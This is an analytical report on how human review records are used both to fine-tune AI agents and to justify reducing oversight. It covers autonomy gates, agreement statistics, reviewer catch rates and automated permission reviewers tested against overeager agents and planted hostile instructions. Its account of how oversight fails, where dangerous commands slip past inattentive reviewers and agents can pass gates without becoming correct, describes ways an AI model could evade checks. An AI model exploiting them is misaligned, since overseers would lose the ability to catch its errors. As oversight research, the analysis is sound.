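# Using human review records both to train AI systems and to justify their autonomy

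## How review records are used to train AI systems and to grant them autonomy

Many organisations now let an AI system propose or carry out work such as refunds, insurance claims, replies to customers and software changes, which a person then checks. This reviewer approves, corrects or rejects the system's decisions, and those choices leave a record. Organisations train the system on that record so that it repeats fewer of the mistakes reviewers caught. They also calculate how often reviewers let the system's decisions stand, and treat a high rate as grounds for letting it act without review. Using the same record for both purposes is a problem because the training changes the rate that the organisation relies on to justify the system's autonomy.

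### One refund, two uses

An online shop might use an AI agent to propose refunds. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, here by looking up orders and issuing credits. A customer of eight years writes that an order arrived damaged. The agent reads the order history, drafts an apology and proposes a $20 credit. A clerk makes the wording warmer and raises the credit to $35, noting as the reason that the customer is loyal and this is not the first failure. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) uses a similar case to introduce a proposed standard for logging work that people and agents share.

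The shop's software now holds a review record, which is a stored case showing what the AI system proposed or did and what the reviewer decided about it. Under CHAP, the record of a changed draft contains the original, the exact edits, the final version, the reviewer's identity, the reason, the policy that applied and the time. Simpler logs are common. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells customers to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the rationale and a timestamp. The shop's record is a disagreement, meaning a case in which the reviewer corrected, rejected or overrode the system, because the clerk changed the credit.

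The first use of the record is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. An engineer can give the model the customer's message with the clerk's version as the target, or give it both the system's version and the clerk's, with the clerk's marked as better. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, making it more likely to offer $35 to the next loyal customer with a broken order. Engineers can also train the model on approvals, but a disagreement is usually more informative because it includes an answer the system did not give.

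The record's second use is in calculating an agreement rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer let stand. If the clerk reviews 50 proposals that week and changes 4 of them, the agreement rate is 46 out of 50, or 92%, and the correction rate is the remaining 8%. The $35 refund counts as one of the four changes, regardless of how large the change was or why the clerk made it.

The shop may want the rate for an autonomy gate, a rule setting the evidence required before a system may act with less review. Shahid and colleagues sketch a gate that requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, override and rejection rates below set limits, a normal abstention rate, and human sign-off. They also list fine-tuning as a possible use of the overrides, but warn that an override is not automatically the right answer because reviewers can be inconsistent,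 biased or rushed. Their gate counts only the records of the version up for promotion, not those of older versions, but it sets no condition on what that version was trained on.

### Two companies that feed reviews back

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb used review records to train AI models in live customer support. In a pilot, 40 support staff compared pairs of AI-written replies while serving customers, marked whether they adopted one, and explained why. Airbnb retrained its models on these annotations, which covered more than 5,000 cases, and cut the time between updates from three months to weeks. It then reported that staff adopted the system's replies 4.5% more often. Adoption is a kind of agreement, so the same kind of decision supplied both the training examples and one of the main results. Airbnb presented the increase as a sign of better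 replies but did not use it to argue for removing staff from the process.

The Chinese logistics carrier SF Express came closer to combining the two uses. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps its auditors decide who is liable for damaged parcels. The system handled 3,349 cases over 22 days. Human auditors still reviewed every case as part of their ordinary work, and their decisions were treated as the correct answers. When five or more errors shared a cause, the developers revised the system's rules. They changed written rules compiled into a program, not a model's parameters, so this was not fine-tuning, but it followed the same loop of review and correction. Zha and colleagues then propose that, as accuracy improves, cases on which agent and human agree "can gradually bypass human review".

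Zha and colleagues' own tests show why it matters which cases an organisation counts. They scored the system on a holdout, a set of cases kept out of training so that performance on them estimates performance on new cases. The holdout contained 1,462 parcels drawn just before the 22 days began, which no later rule change could have targeted. They also scored the system on 894 parcels from a recent week whose patterns had guided the latest rule changes. Between an earlier version of the rules and the current one, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points on the holdout and by 1.7 points on the recent parcels. They advise readers to rely on the 0.3-point gain.

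### From a sample to future cases

The shop's 92% describes 50 refunds that the clerk has already reviewed. To decide whether to stop reviewing, the manager needs to know what share of all future proposals the clerk would let stand, which nobody can observe directly. That share can be estimated if the 50 cases resemble a random draw from the future ones and the agent stays the same. With 4 corrections in 50, the usual 95% interval for the long-run correction rate runs from about 3% to about 19%. With 40 corrections in 500, it narrows to between 6% and 11%.

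Those two conditions matter more than the width of the interval, and a larger sample does not make them hold. The first fails when customers change at Christmas or policies change in spring. Fine-tuning is meant to change the agent, so it breaks the second. The shop also cannot test the new version on the 50 old refunds, because that version was trained on some of them.

### The gate in *The Digital Apprentice*

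In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) write an autonomy gate as a formula, so readers can see exactly where training enters. Both work at Pheo, a company that builds software for directing AI agents. In their framework, an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. At first it only observes. It then drafts in a sandbox, where a supervisor checks everything. At the next level, a person must approve its drafts before they have any outside effect. At the top level, it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. After the last promotion, the refund agent issues credits without a clerk's approval.

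A person alone decides when the agent may leave the observing stage. Each later promotion goes through these steps:

1. Divide the agent's outputs for the skill into consecutive windows of N outputs, with no overlap. Give each output x the value c(x) = 1 if a person had to correct it and c(x) = 0 if not. The correction rate of a window W is the average, ρ(W) = Σ c(x) / N.
2. Compare the current window with the one three windows earlier. The rate must have fallen: ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_{t−3}).
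3. Check the current rate against a fixed ceiling: ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr.
4. If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, meaning some automatic method of grading outputs, at least a set proportion of the window's outputs must reach a set score. Without a scorer this step lapses.
5. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records the authorisation.

Demotion is easier because the system automatically moves a skill down when the correction rate exceeds another threshold, or when incoming work differs too much from what it has handled before.

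Weber and Taneja set the gap at three windows and leave the other numbers to whoever deploys the system. Suppose the shop picks windows of 50 refunds and a ceiling of 10%, and the clerk makes 9, 8, 6 and 4 corrections in four successive windows. The correction rate has fallen from 18% to 8%, so it is lower than three windows earlier and under the ceiling. If the shop has no scorer, the only remaining requirement is the signature.

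The second step, which requires the correction rate to fall, is a weaker test than it looks. An agent that never improves, with a constant true correction rate of 8%, would by chance show a lower rate in its latest window of 50 than three windows earlier about 43% of the time. A skill that needed no corrections from the start could never pass, because its rate cannot fall below zero. The decision to grant autonomy therefore depends mostly on the ceiling and on the person who signs.

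#### Where the corrections go next

The same corrections that enter ρ also change the agent. Weber and Taneja describe two phases. In the first, the system stores each correction in "decision memory" as a preference pair, made up of the rejected version and the preferred one. When a similar request arrives, the system retrieves the pair to guide the new output. The underlying model doesn't change, the effect appears within hours, and the operator can undo it. In the second phase, once enough pairs have accumulated, the operator exports them for fine-tuning. Weber and Taneja leave the thresholds for fine-tuning to future work, but they propose rejecting any update that lowers the quality scores.

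The clerk's corrections from the first window can shape the agent's proposals in the second, third and fourth, and the gate compares the fourth window with the first. Learning from corrections therefore helps the agent meet both conditions on the correction rate. This is partly intended, since an agent that has learned the shop's refund policy should need fewer corrections. The windows also do not overlap, so no corrected case counts twice.

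But the formula does not account for why the rate fell. The agent may have learned the policy, it may be seeing the same few kinds of complaint and retrieving the clerk's earlier answers, or it may have picked up a writing style that the clerk tends not to question. All three give the same ρ, but an unsupervised agent would handle an unfamiliar refund very differently in each case. The quality score could help distinguish them if it came from independent material. However, one of the scorers that Weber and Taneja suggest for ranking drafts measures closeness to examples that people have already approved, so a gate built on it would use the reviewer's past approvals a second time.

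The paper does address a weakness in human review. A low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so the paper proposes monitoring the reviewer's engagement and recommends periodic seeded checks, which are planted cases with known answers. The pilot did not test the gate itself. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, with one language model writing and another grading, and it measured quality scores rather than corrections over successive windows.

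### Other published gates

Several other designs count reviewers' decisions in a similar way. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. An agent that scores 91 or above gets full access, with checks only after the fact. Operators' rejections cap its safety score, so if they reject 30% of its proposals, that score can be at most 70. Retraining that reduces rejections raises the cap. Promotion under the error-rate rule in *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, requires three to eight work cycles with errors below a threshold, depending on the level.

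Agent Control Plane's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, the documentation of an open-source project for agents that manage computing clusters, gives the clearest numerical thresholds for autonomy. By default, human approval ends when an agent has at least 50 executions and 92% accuracy over the last 50 reviewer verdicts, unless an administrator has set a lower limit for the resource. The project's developers separate two judgments that most systems merge. The person who approves an action decides whether it should run. Someone else may grade the agent's diagnosis later, and only that grade affects promotion. This is an improvement on counting approvals. But their worked example still contains a feedback loop. A model update lowers recent accuracy to 82%, and the agent loses its autonomy. Engineers then roll back or retrain the model, accuracy recovers on the same measure, and the software promotes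 the agent again.

The overlap between training data and evidence for autonomy is a design choice, and some systems avoid it. The gates for coding agents in *Soei* (2026) include a score on a fixed "golden" test set. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan, that learns from its own confirmed failures in production. The failures used for learning and the cases used for evaluation come from separate sources and are never mixed, and a person approves every release.

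### Less human approval in practice

People are already giving agents more autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. Some of the shift may only reflect people changing a default setting they disliked.

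Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than a falling intervention count alone because it includes an outcome. One weakness is that Claude, the model used in the agent, judged which tasks had succeeded.

OpenAI made a more deliberate change in April 2026. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and used to stop for the user's permission when it needed to do something outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate Codex agent, a model reviewer in this report's terms, gives or refuses that permission. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 reach the sandbox boundary, the model reviewer approves 713,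 and the agent stops to ask a person 3 times. Overall, sessions halt for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits do not change.

OpenAI supported the swap with evidence on usability and safety. The model reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from the company's internal use. Trębacz and colleagues rightly treat this figure as a measure of usability, because they measured it against requests that users had approved. It shows that the model reviewer seldom blocks requests that users approve, but it is little evidence of whether the reviewer blocks those that should be stopped. To test safety, they turned largely to synthetic cases, on the grounds that ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The model reviewer refused 90.3%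 of cases in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions and 99.3% of attacks that planted hostile instructions in material the agent read.

Anthropic had meanwhile built its own automated check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using records of disagreement as test cases, including 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The check missed 17% of them. In August 2026 the company made the check the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users were approving 97% of permission prompts and that the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. When the company planted one dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the check blocked 89% of the same commands.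 Anthropic treated the 97% approval rate as evidence against the reviewers, but under most autonomy gates it would have counted in the agent's favor.

Neither Anthropic's February figures nor OpenAI's account of Auto-review reports training a model on users' approvals or refusals. The refund shop does train on its review records. It fine-tunes its agent on the 27 disagreements from four windows, and in the next window of 50 the clerk makes only 2 corrections, which raises agreement to 96%. To decide whether the agent may pay refunds that nobody checks, the manager has to work out what a rising agreement rate shows once the system has trained on the disagreements.

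## What an agreement rate measures

The refund shop's 96% agreement rate depends on the clerk as much as on the agent. It rises when the agent proposes better refunds, but also when the clerk is tired, hurried or more trusting than last month. The same is true of any system that people review, even if it was never trained on their reviews.

### Agreement, correctness and harm

The shop's log gives the share of proposals that this clerk let stand, but a careful colleague might let a different share stand. To find out, the manager could arrange a blind review, in which the colleague judges each case from the order history without seeing the agent's answer or the clerk's verdict.

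Agreement with a careful colleague does not guarantee correctness, because people who judge independently can make the same mistake. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared an AI judge of teaching videos with 12 raters who had teaching experience. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 raters, scoring without the AI's help, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake, so measuring it by agreement with the raters would have counted against it on that item even though it was right.

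The manager also needs to know how often the agent would cause serious harm if nobody reviewed it. In the log, changing an amount from $20 to $35 and stopping a fraudulent $5,000 credit each count as one correction. The log also covers a period when a clerk was checking the agent's work. If the agent is wrong on 10% of refunds and the clerk catches 60% of those mistakes, customers receive a wrong refund 4% of the time now and 10% once the clerk stops checking. Complaints from the reviewed period would reflect only the 4%.

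A decision about autonomy should depend on how often the system is correct and how much harm its errors would do without review, because no clerk will check its output after the promotion. Most of the gates in the previous section rely instead on how often the clerk agreed with the system.

### The formula

Suppose the agent is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong answers and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. A proposal stands if it is right and the reviewer leaves it alone, or if it is wrong and the reviewer misses it. Leaving sampling error aside, the agreement rate A is therefore:

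A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation for a language model that grades another model's answers, with human judgment as the truth. In review records, the human reviewer is the imperfect grader. As in the paper's simplest example, a reviewer who approves everything produces 100% agreement however bad the answers are.

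Very different situations produce the shop's original 92%:

| Agent's error rate (e) | Errors the clerk catches (d) | Right answers the clerk overturns (f) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to catch | 8% | 92% |
| 8% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 60% | 2.2% | 92% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 92% |
| 50% | 16% | 0% | 92% |

Rearranging the formula gives A = (1 − f) − e(d − f). The difference d − f is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who rejects right and wrong answers equally often. Each one-point drop in the agent's error rate raises agreement by J points. If the reviewer's J is 0.1, cutting the agent's error rate from 20% to 10% raises agreement by one point, which a gate based on 50 cases could not detect.

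If the shop knew d and f, it could calculate the error rate as e = (1 − f − A) / (d − f). Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Estimating d and f requires a calibration set of cases for which someone has established the right answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and an evaluator needs about 200 such cases to estimate accuracy with an interval narrower than 10 points.

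The correction becomes unreliable when the reviewer misses many errors. With 92% agreement and f at 2%, the agent's error rate is 10% if the clerk catches 60% of errors, 16% if the clerk catches 40%, and 33% if the clerk catches 20%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low, since changing the estimator often won't help.

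A rougher calculation needs only A and d. Every error the clerk catches leads to a correction, so caught errors cannot exceed total corrections, and e ≤ (1 − A) / d. At 92% agreement, the error rate is at most about 13% if the clerk catches 60% of errors, and at most 40% if the clerk catches 20%. A can be calculated from the log, but to measure d, somebody has to know which proposals were wrong without relying on the clerk.

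### Rare dangers and Cohen's kappa

Two raters will agree most of the time whenever one verdict is far more common than the other. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement between two raters, p_o, and compares it with p_e, the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept to their usual share of yes and no verdicts:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

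Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a coding agent asks permission to run 10,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous. The reviewer approves 97% of all the commands and catches the dangerous ones at about the rate Anthropic measured among its testers.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe command | 9,657 | 293 | 9,950 |
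| Dangerous command | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The log shows 97% agreement, yet the reviewer let through 43 of the 50 dangerous commands. The reviewer judged 9,664 of the 10,000 commands correctly, so the observed agreement with the truth (p_o) is 96.64%. Someone who rejected 3% of commands at random would judge 96.53% correctly on average, which is the agreement expected by chance (p_e). Kappa between the reviewer's decisions and the truth is therefore about 0.03, where 0 means no better than chance.

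A different reviewer might reject 45 of the dangerous commands and 255 safe ones. The log would again contain 9,700 approvals and 300 rejections, so the agreement rate would be the same, but 5 dangerous commands would run instead of 43.

Kappa rises only to 0.25, even though the reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous commands, because those commands are so rare that false alarms dominate the calculation. Youden's J rises from 0.11 to 0.87. It does not depend on how common dangerous commands are, which is one reason Fiedler favors it for choosing judges. Where dangerous actions are rare, reporting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately is more useful than combining them into one score.

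An approval log alone cannot yield a useful kappa. Both sets of verdicts must vary, but the agent implicitly says yes to everything it proposes. Observed agreement therefore equals chance agreement, and kappa is 0 at any approval rate below 100%. If the agent chooses among several answers, such as paying, refusing or escalating, kappa between agent and clerk is informative, but it still measures agreement with the clerk.

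### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured a catch rate directly in its August 2026 study of Claude Code's automated check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

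The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check, a classifier, blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command the tester had approved, and in 6 the tester blocked one the classifier allowed. By subtraction, 110 commands got past both. The testers would also have been a poor second check, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

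Testers became less attentive as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. A gate that requires a longer run of approvals may therefore count more approvals given when reviewers are least attentive.

The study has limits. Testers with none of their own code at stake may approve more readily than an owner would, although knowing they were being evaluated might have made them less ready to approve. Each tester faced a single, blatant danger, so the result does not show how people handle subtle ones. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so their J is unknown. Anthropic was also studying its own product, in support of a change it wanted to make. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

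The 97% approval rate comes from Claude Code's ordinary users, not from the testers. Anthropic accepts that most of their prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests reflexive clicking. If ordinary users also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the formula would allow the share of commands that are dangerous to be anywhere from zero to 22%. Nobody believes it is as high as 22%, but the approval rate alone can't rule that out.

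The rate also depends on what the product asks people to approve. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so a gate for the same product could use an agreement rate of 61% or 97%. An earlier Anthropic article reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. If the figures are comparable, rejections of these requests fell from 7% to 3%, but this could be because the agent improved or because users paid less attention.

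Anthropic came closer to measuring harm in a separate analysis of May and June 2026 sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for damage and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. These rates are more relevant to a decision about autonomy than approval counts, but they apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

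### Reviewers who know the AI may be wrong

The raters in *EduPanel* worked under better conditions. Each of the 12 raters first scored 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching, from 1 to 5, without AI help. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. Dong and colleagues told the raters that the AI judge could be wrong and that they should verify its scores rather than copy them, but did not tell them that some of the scores were planted errors, at least two points away from the AI's real scores.

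Across 26 valid planted errors, the raters signalled disagreement 44% of the time, compared with 10% for the AI's sound scores, which gives a J of about 0.34. They caught 51% of errors that scored a video too high and 40% of those that scored it too low. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Given one planted error and one sound score, a rater would show less agreement with the planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Dong and colleagues reasonably conclude that the raters were not accepting the AI's output blindly, although the raters missed more than half of the planted errors.

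The raters then revised their own scores in 21% of ratings involving a planted error and in 17% of those involving a sound AI score. A log that recorded only revisions would barely show a difference between the two, even though the same raters had just expressed much more disagreement with the planted errors.

Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice, so a single catch rate can mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. An agent can therefore keep a good agreement rate if most of its remaining mistakes are silent.

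Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. An organisation therefore can't learn how many errors its reviewers catch by asking how confident they are.

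### The reviewer has already seen the answer

A clerk who reviews a draft refund starts from the AI's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. On most review screens, correcting takes more effort than approving, because approval takes one click while a correction means rewriting the reply and giving a reason.

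*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these percentages don't transfer to a working clinic. But the opening run of correct answers resembles the track record that would help a system pass an autonomy gate.

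A related fault in evaluation, known in diagnostic research as incorporation bias, arises when the result of the test under study helps determine the "truth" that researchers score it against. The shop does this when it treats the clerk's edited version as the right answer. A clerk who starts from the agent's $20 may raise it only to $35, even though the same clerk would have paid $50 if starting from a blank form. The shop then scores the agent against an answer that the agent's own draft helped produce.

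Dong and colleagues' data contain a possible example, although they do not use the term. A researcher settled the reference scores after reading the raters' opinions and the AI judge's comments. The AI judge differed from that reference by 0.55 points on average, and from the raters' blind scores by 0.85. A version built on a different model, whose comments were not used to set the reference, differed by 1.00 from the reference and 0.87 from the blind scores. The first judge therefore looks almost twice as accurate as the second when measured against the reference, but about equally accurate when measured against the blind scores. Part of its advantage may be genuine, since its comments identified real errors such as the DNA mistake. Dong and colleagues sensibly use the blind scores as their main comparison with human raters.

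Adding a second reviewer does not remove the problem if both see the same AI output. The raters in *EduPanel* agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their accuracy also improved, so the AI probably helped them. But their opinions became less independent, so agreement between two such reviewers is weaker confirmation than it appears.

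### Cases without a verdict

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a week and the clerk checks only the 200 largest, approving 184. The agreement rate is 92%, whether the agent was wrong on 2% or 20% of the other 800. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the data contain verdicts only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. The rate may understate the agent's quality if the clerk gets the difficult cases, and will probably overstate it if the clerk chooses quick ones.

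A rejection can hide information too. When the clerk refuses a refund to a customer who seems dishonest, the shop may never learn whether the customer was telling the truth, so the record shows a disagreement but not who was right.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people cannot check every decision in high-volume work. But it warns that errors in unsampled cases may go unnoticed, particularly if a system performs worse for some groups. It recommends representative samples, with closer scrutiny where risk is high or confidence is low. If an organisation adds extra high-risk or low-confidence cases to a representative sample, it has to weight the results before calculating an overall agreement rate, because those cases will be overrepresented.

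Other logs contain approvals of commands that nobody judged. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 62% had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Suppose an agent tries to run 100 commands, 70 of them under such rules, and the user approves 29 of the other 30. Agreement is 97% if the log counts only the 30 prompts, and 99% if it also counts as approved the 70 commands that ran without one.

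Users often express disagreement in ways that a log of permission clicks would miss. In real Claude Code sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3% rejection rate for permissions, since a user may allow every command and then object to the result. Even a formal override can go unrecorded. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect interviewed in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, says that companies usually store the final outcome but do not always record the disagreement separately.

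### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against a partner or former partner will attack her again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) describes a version in which an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. The software weights the answers, adds them up and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The officer may raise the level, which determines what protection the woman receives.

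Officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. The EDPS attributes this figure to an external audit, but Eticas, which carried out the audit, took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The Interior Ministry had not given Eticas access to its data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces the figure to 2014. The form Eticas examined dates from 2019, so the 95% describes how officers treated an older version.

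The system's design makes the figure even harder to interpret. Officers could not lower a level, so when an officer thought one was too high, the record still showed agreement. Officers also supplied the answers from which the software calculated the level, so some agreement was likely from the start. Workload may also increase agreement. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic made them busier.

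The EDPS writes that "high concordance may reflect trust in the tool", but adds that it raises questions about whether officers are exercising their own judgment. People Managing People's account changes "trust" to "warranted trust". The EDPS does not say the trust was warranted, and the 95% agreement rate does not show whether it was.

Evidence on outcomes could show whether VioGén's risk scores are accurate. In The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), the criminologist Medina Ariza describes the published research on VioGén as relatively positive, but notes criticism that the evaluators work on the tool with the government. Outcomes are also hard to interpret. Police protect women at the higher risk levels, so a year without an attack could mean that the software overestimated the risk or that the protection worked. Eticas reports that researchers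 consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons.

### When high agreement is deserved

Reviewers may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is right. Checking all 10,000 commands closely to find 50 dangerous ones would take a long time, and a user who rejects 39% of plans but 3% of commands may be concentrating on the decisions where review helps most. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run unattended more often but also interrupt it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* links the longer periods of autonomous work to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product, none of which implies carelessness.

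Professionals don't always absorb what an AI system gives them, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received assessments from a chatbot before seeing patients. The researchers tried to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic, but it doesn't establish how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

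A poor catch rate also weakens the case for keeping the reviewer. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the clerk catches 13.6% of those errors, ending the reviews raises the share of cases with an uncaught error from 8.6% to 10%. Anthropic made a similar argument for its classifier, but it replaced the reviewer with a check that caught far more. If a shop removes the clerk without adding another check, its agreement rate is still little evidence that the agent is safe alone.

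High agreement is evidence of a low error rate once the organisation knows that its reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer agrees with the agent 97% of the time and catches 90% of its errors, the agent's error rate can be at most 3.3%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the limit is 22%. The shop can estimate the clerk's catch rate by planting errors among the ordinary refunds, provided that they resemble the mistakes the agent really makes. A limit of 3.3% may be enough for refunds, but it is far too high for commands that could delete a production database, so the manager would need evidence about those commands in particular.

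The catch rate may not carry over to another version of the agent. Fiedler had a language model, Mistral Large, judge two other models' answers to the same set of biology questions. Mistral's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, and the interval around the lower figure included zero. Applying the calibration from one model to both could even reverse which appeared more accurate. Human reviewers may vary less, but a clerk who has learned to spot the old agent's mistakes has had no practice spotting its fine-tuned successor's.

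## How training on disagreements changes the agreement rate

The refund shop's clerk made 4 corrections in 50 before the shop fine-tuned its agent and 2 in 50 afterwards. That drop could be luck, since an agent with an unchanged correction rate of 8% would get 2 or fewer corrections in about 23% of such windows. But suppose the lower rate holds over hundreds of refunds. The manager still has to decide whether 96% agreement from an agent trained on the clerk's corrections is as good a reason to stop reviewing as 96% from an agent that never saw them. Usually it is a weaker reason. The argument runs as follows:

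1. The organisation treats agreement between reviewer and system as evidence that the system's decisions are correct.
2. Engineers fine-tune the system on the disagreements, which are the cases that lower the agreement rate.
3. That training can raise agreement in ways that do not make the decisions more correct.
4. So a given agreement rate supports autonomy less after the training than before it.

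### Agreement as evidence and as a training target

Premise 1 is true of most published autonomy gates, which count little besides corrections or approvals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes training models on cases that experts decide consistently, and similarly suggests that the resulting agreement may help people trust the model. It leaves for future work the risk that experts are consistent because they share a misconception. The argument is much weaker for an organisation that relies on other evidence, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands, because premise 1 is then false.

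Premise 2 describes a common practice, though not the only one. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports on a chatbot for staff at the chip company NVIDIA. Users gave it 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings, and the developers searched the 495 for causes they could fix. They traced 26 to questions sent to the wrong part of the system and estimated that about 16 more came from badly reworded queries. *SEEK* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades search results at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Any disagreement between the system and the human label is a candidate for an update. Recurring gaps lead to new written guidance, and other errors accumulate until engineers next retrain the models.

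Some organisations train on approvals as well, but this does not avoid the problem, because it also trains the system on wrong answers that the reviewer let stand.

### An invented example with 1,000 decisions

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The reviewer overturns 60 of the wrong decisions, misses the other 40, and mistakenly overturns 20 of the right ones. The reviewer disagrees with 80 decisions in total, so the agreement rate is 92%, while accuracy, the share of the system's decisions that are right, is 90%.

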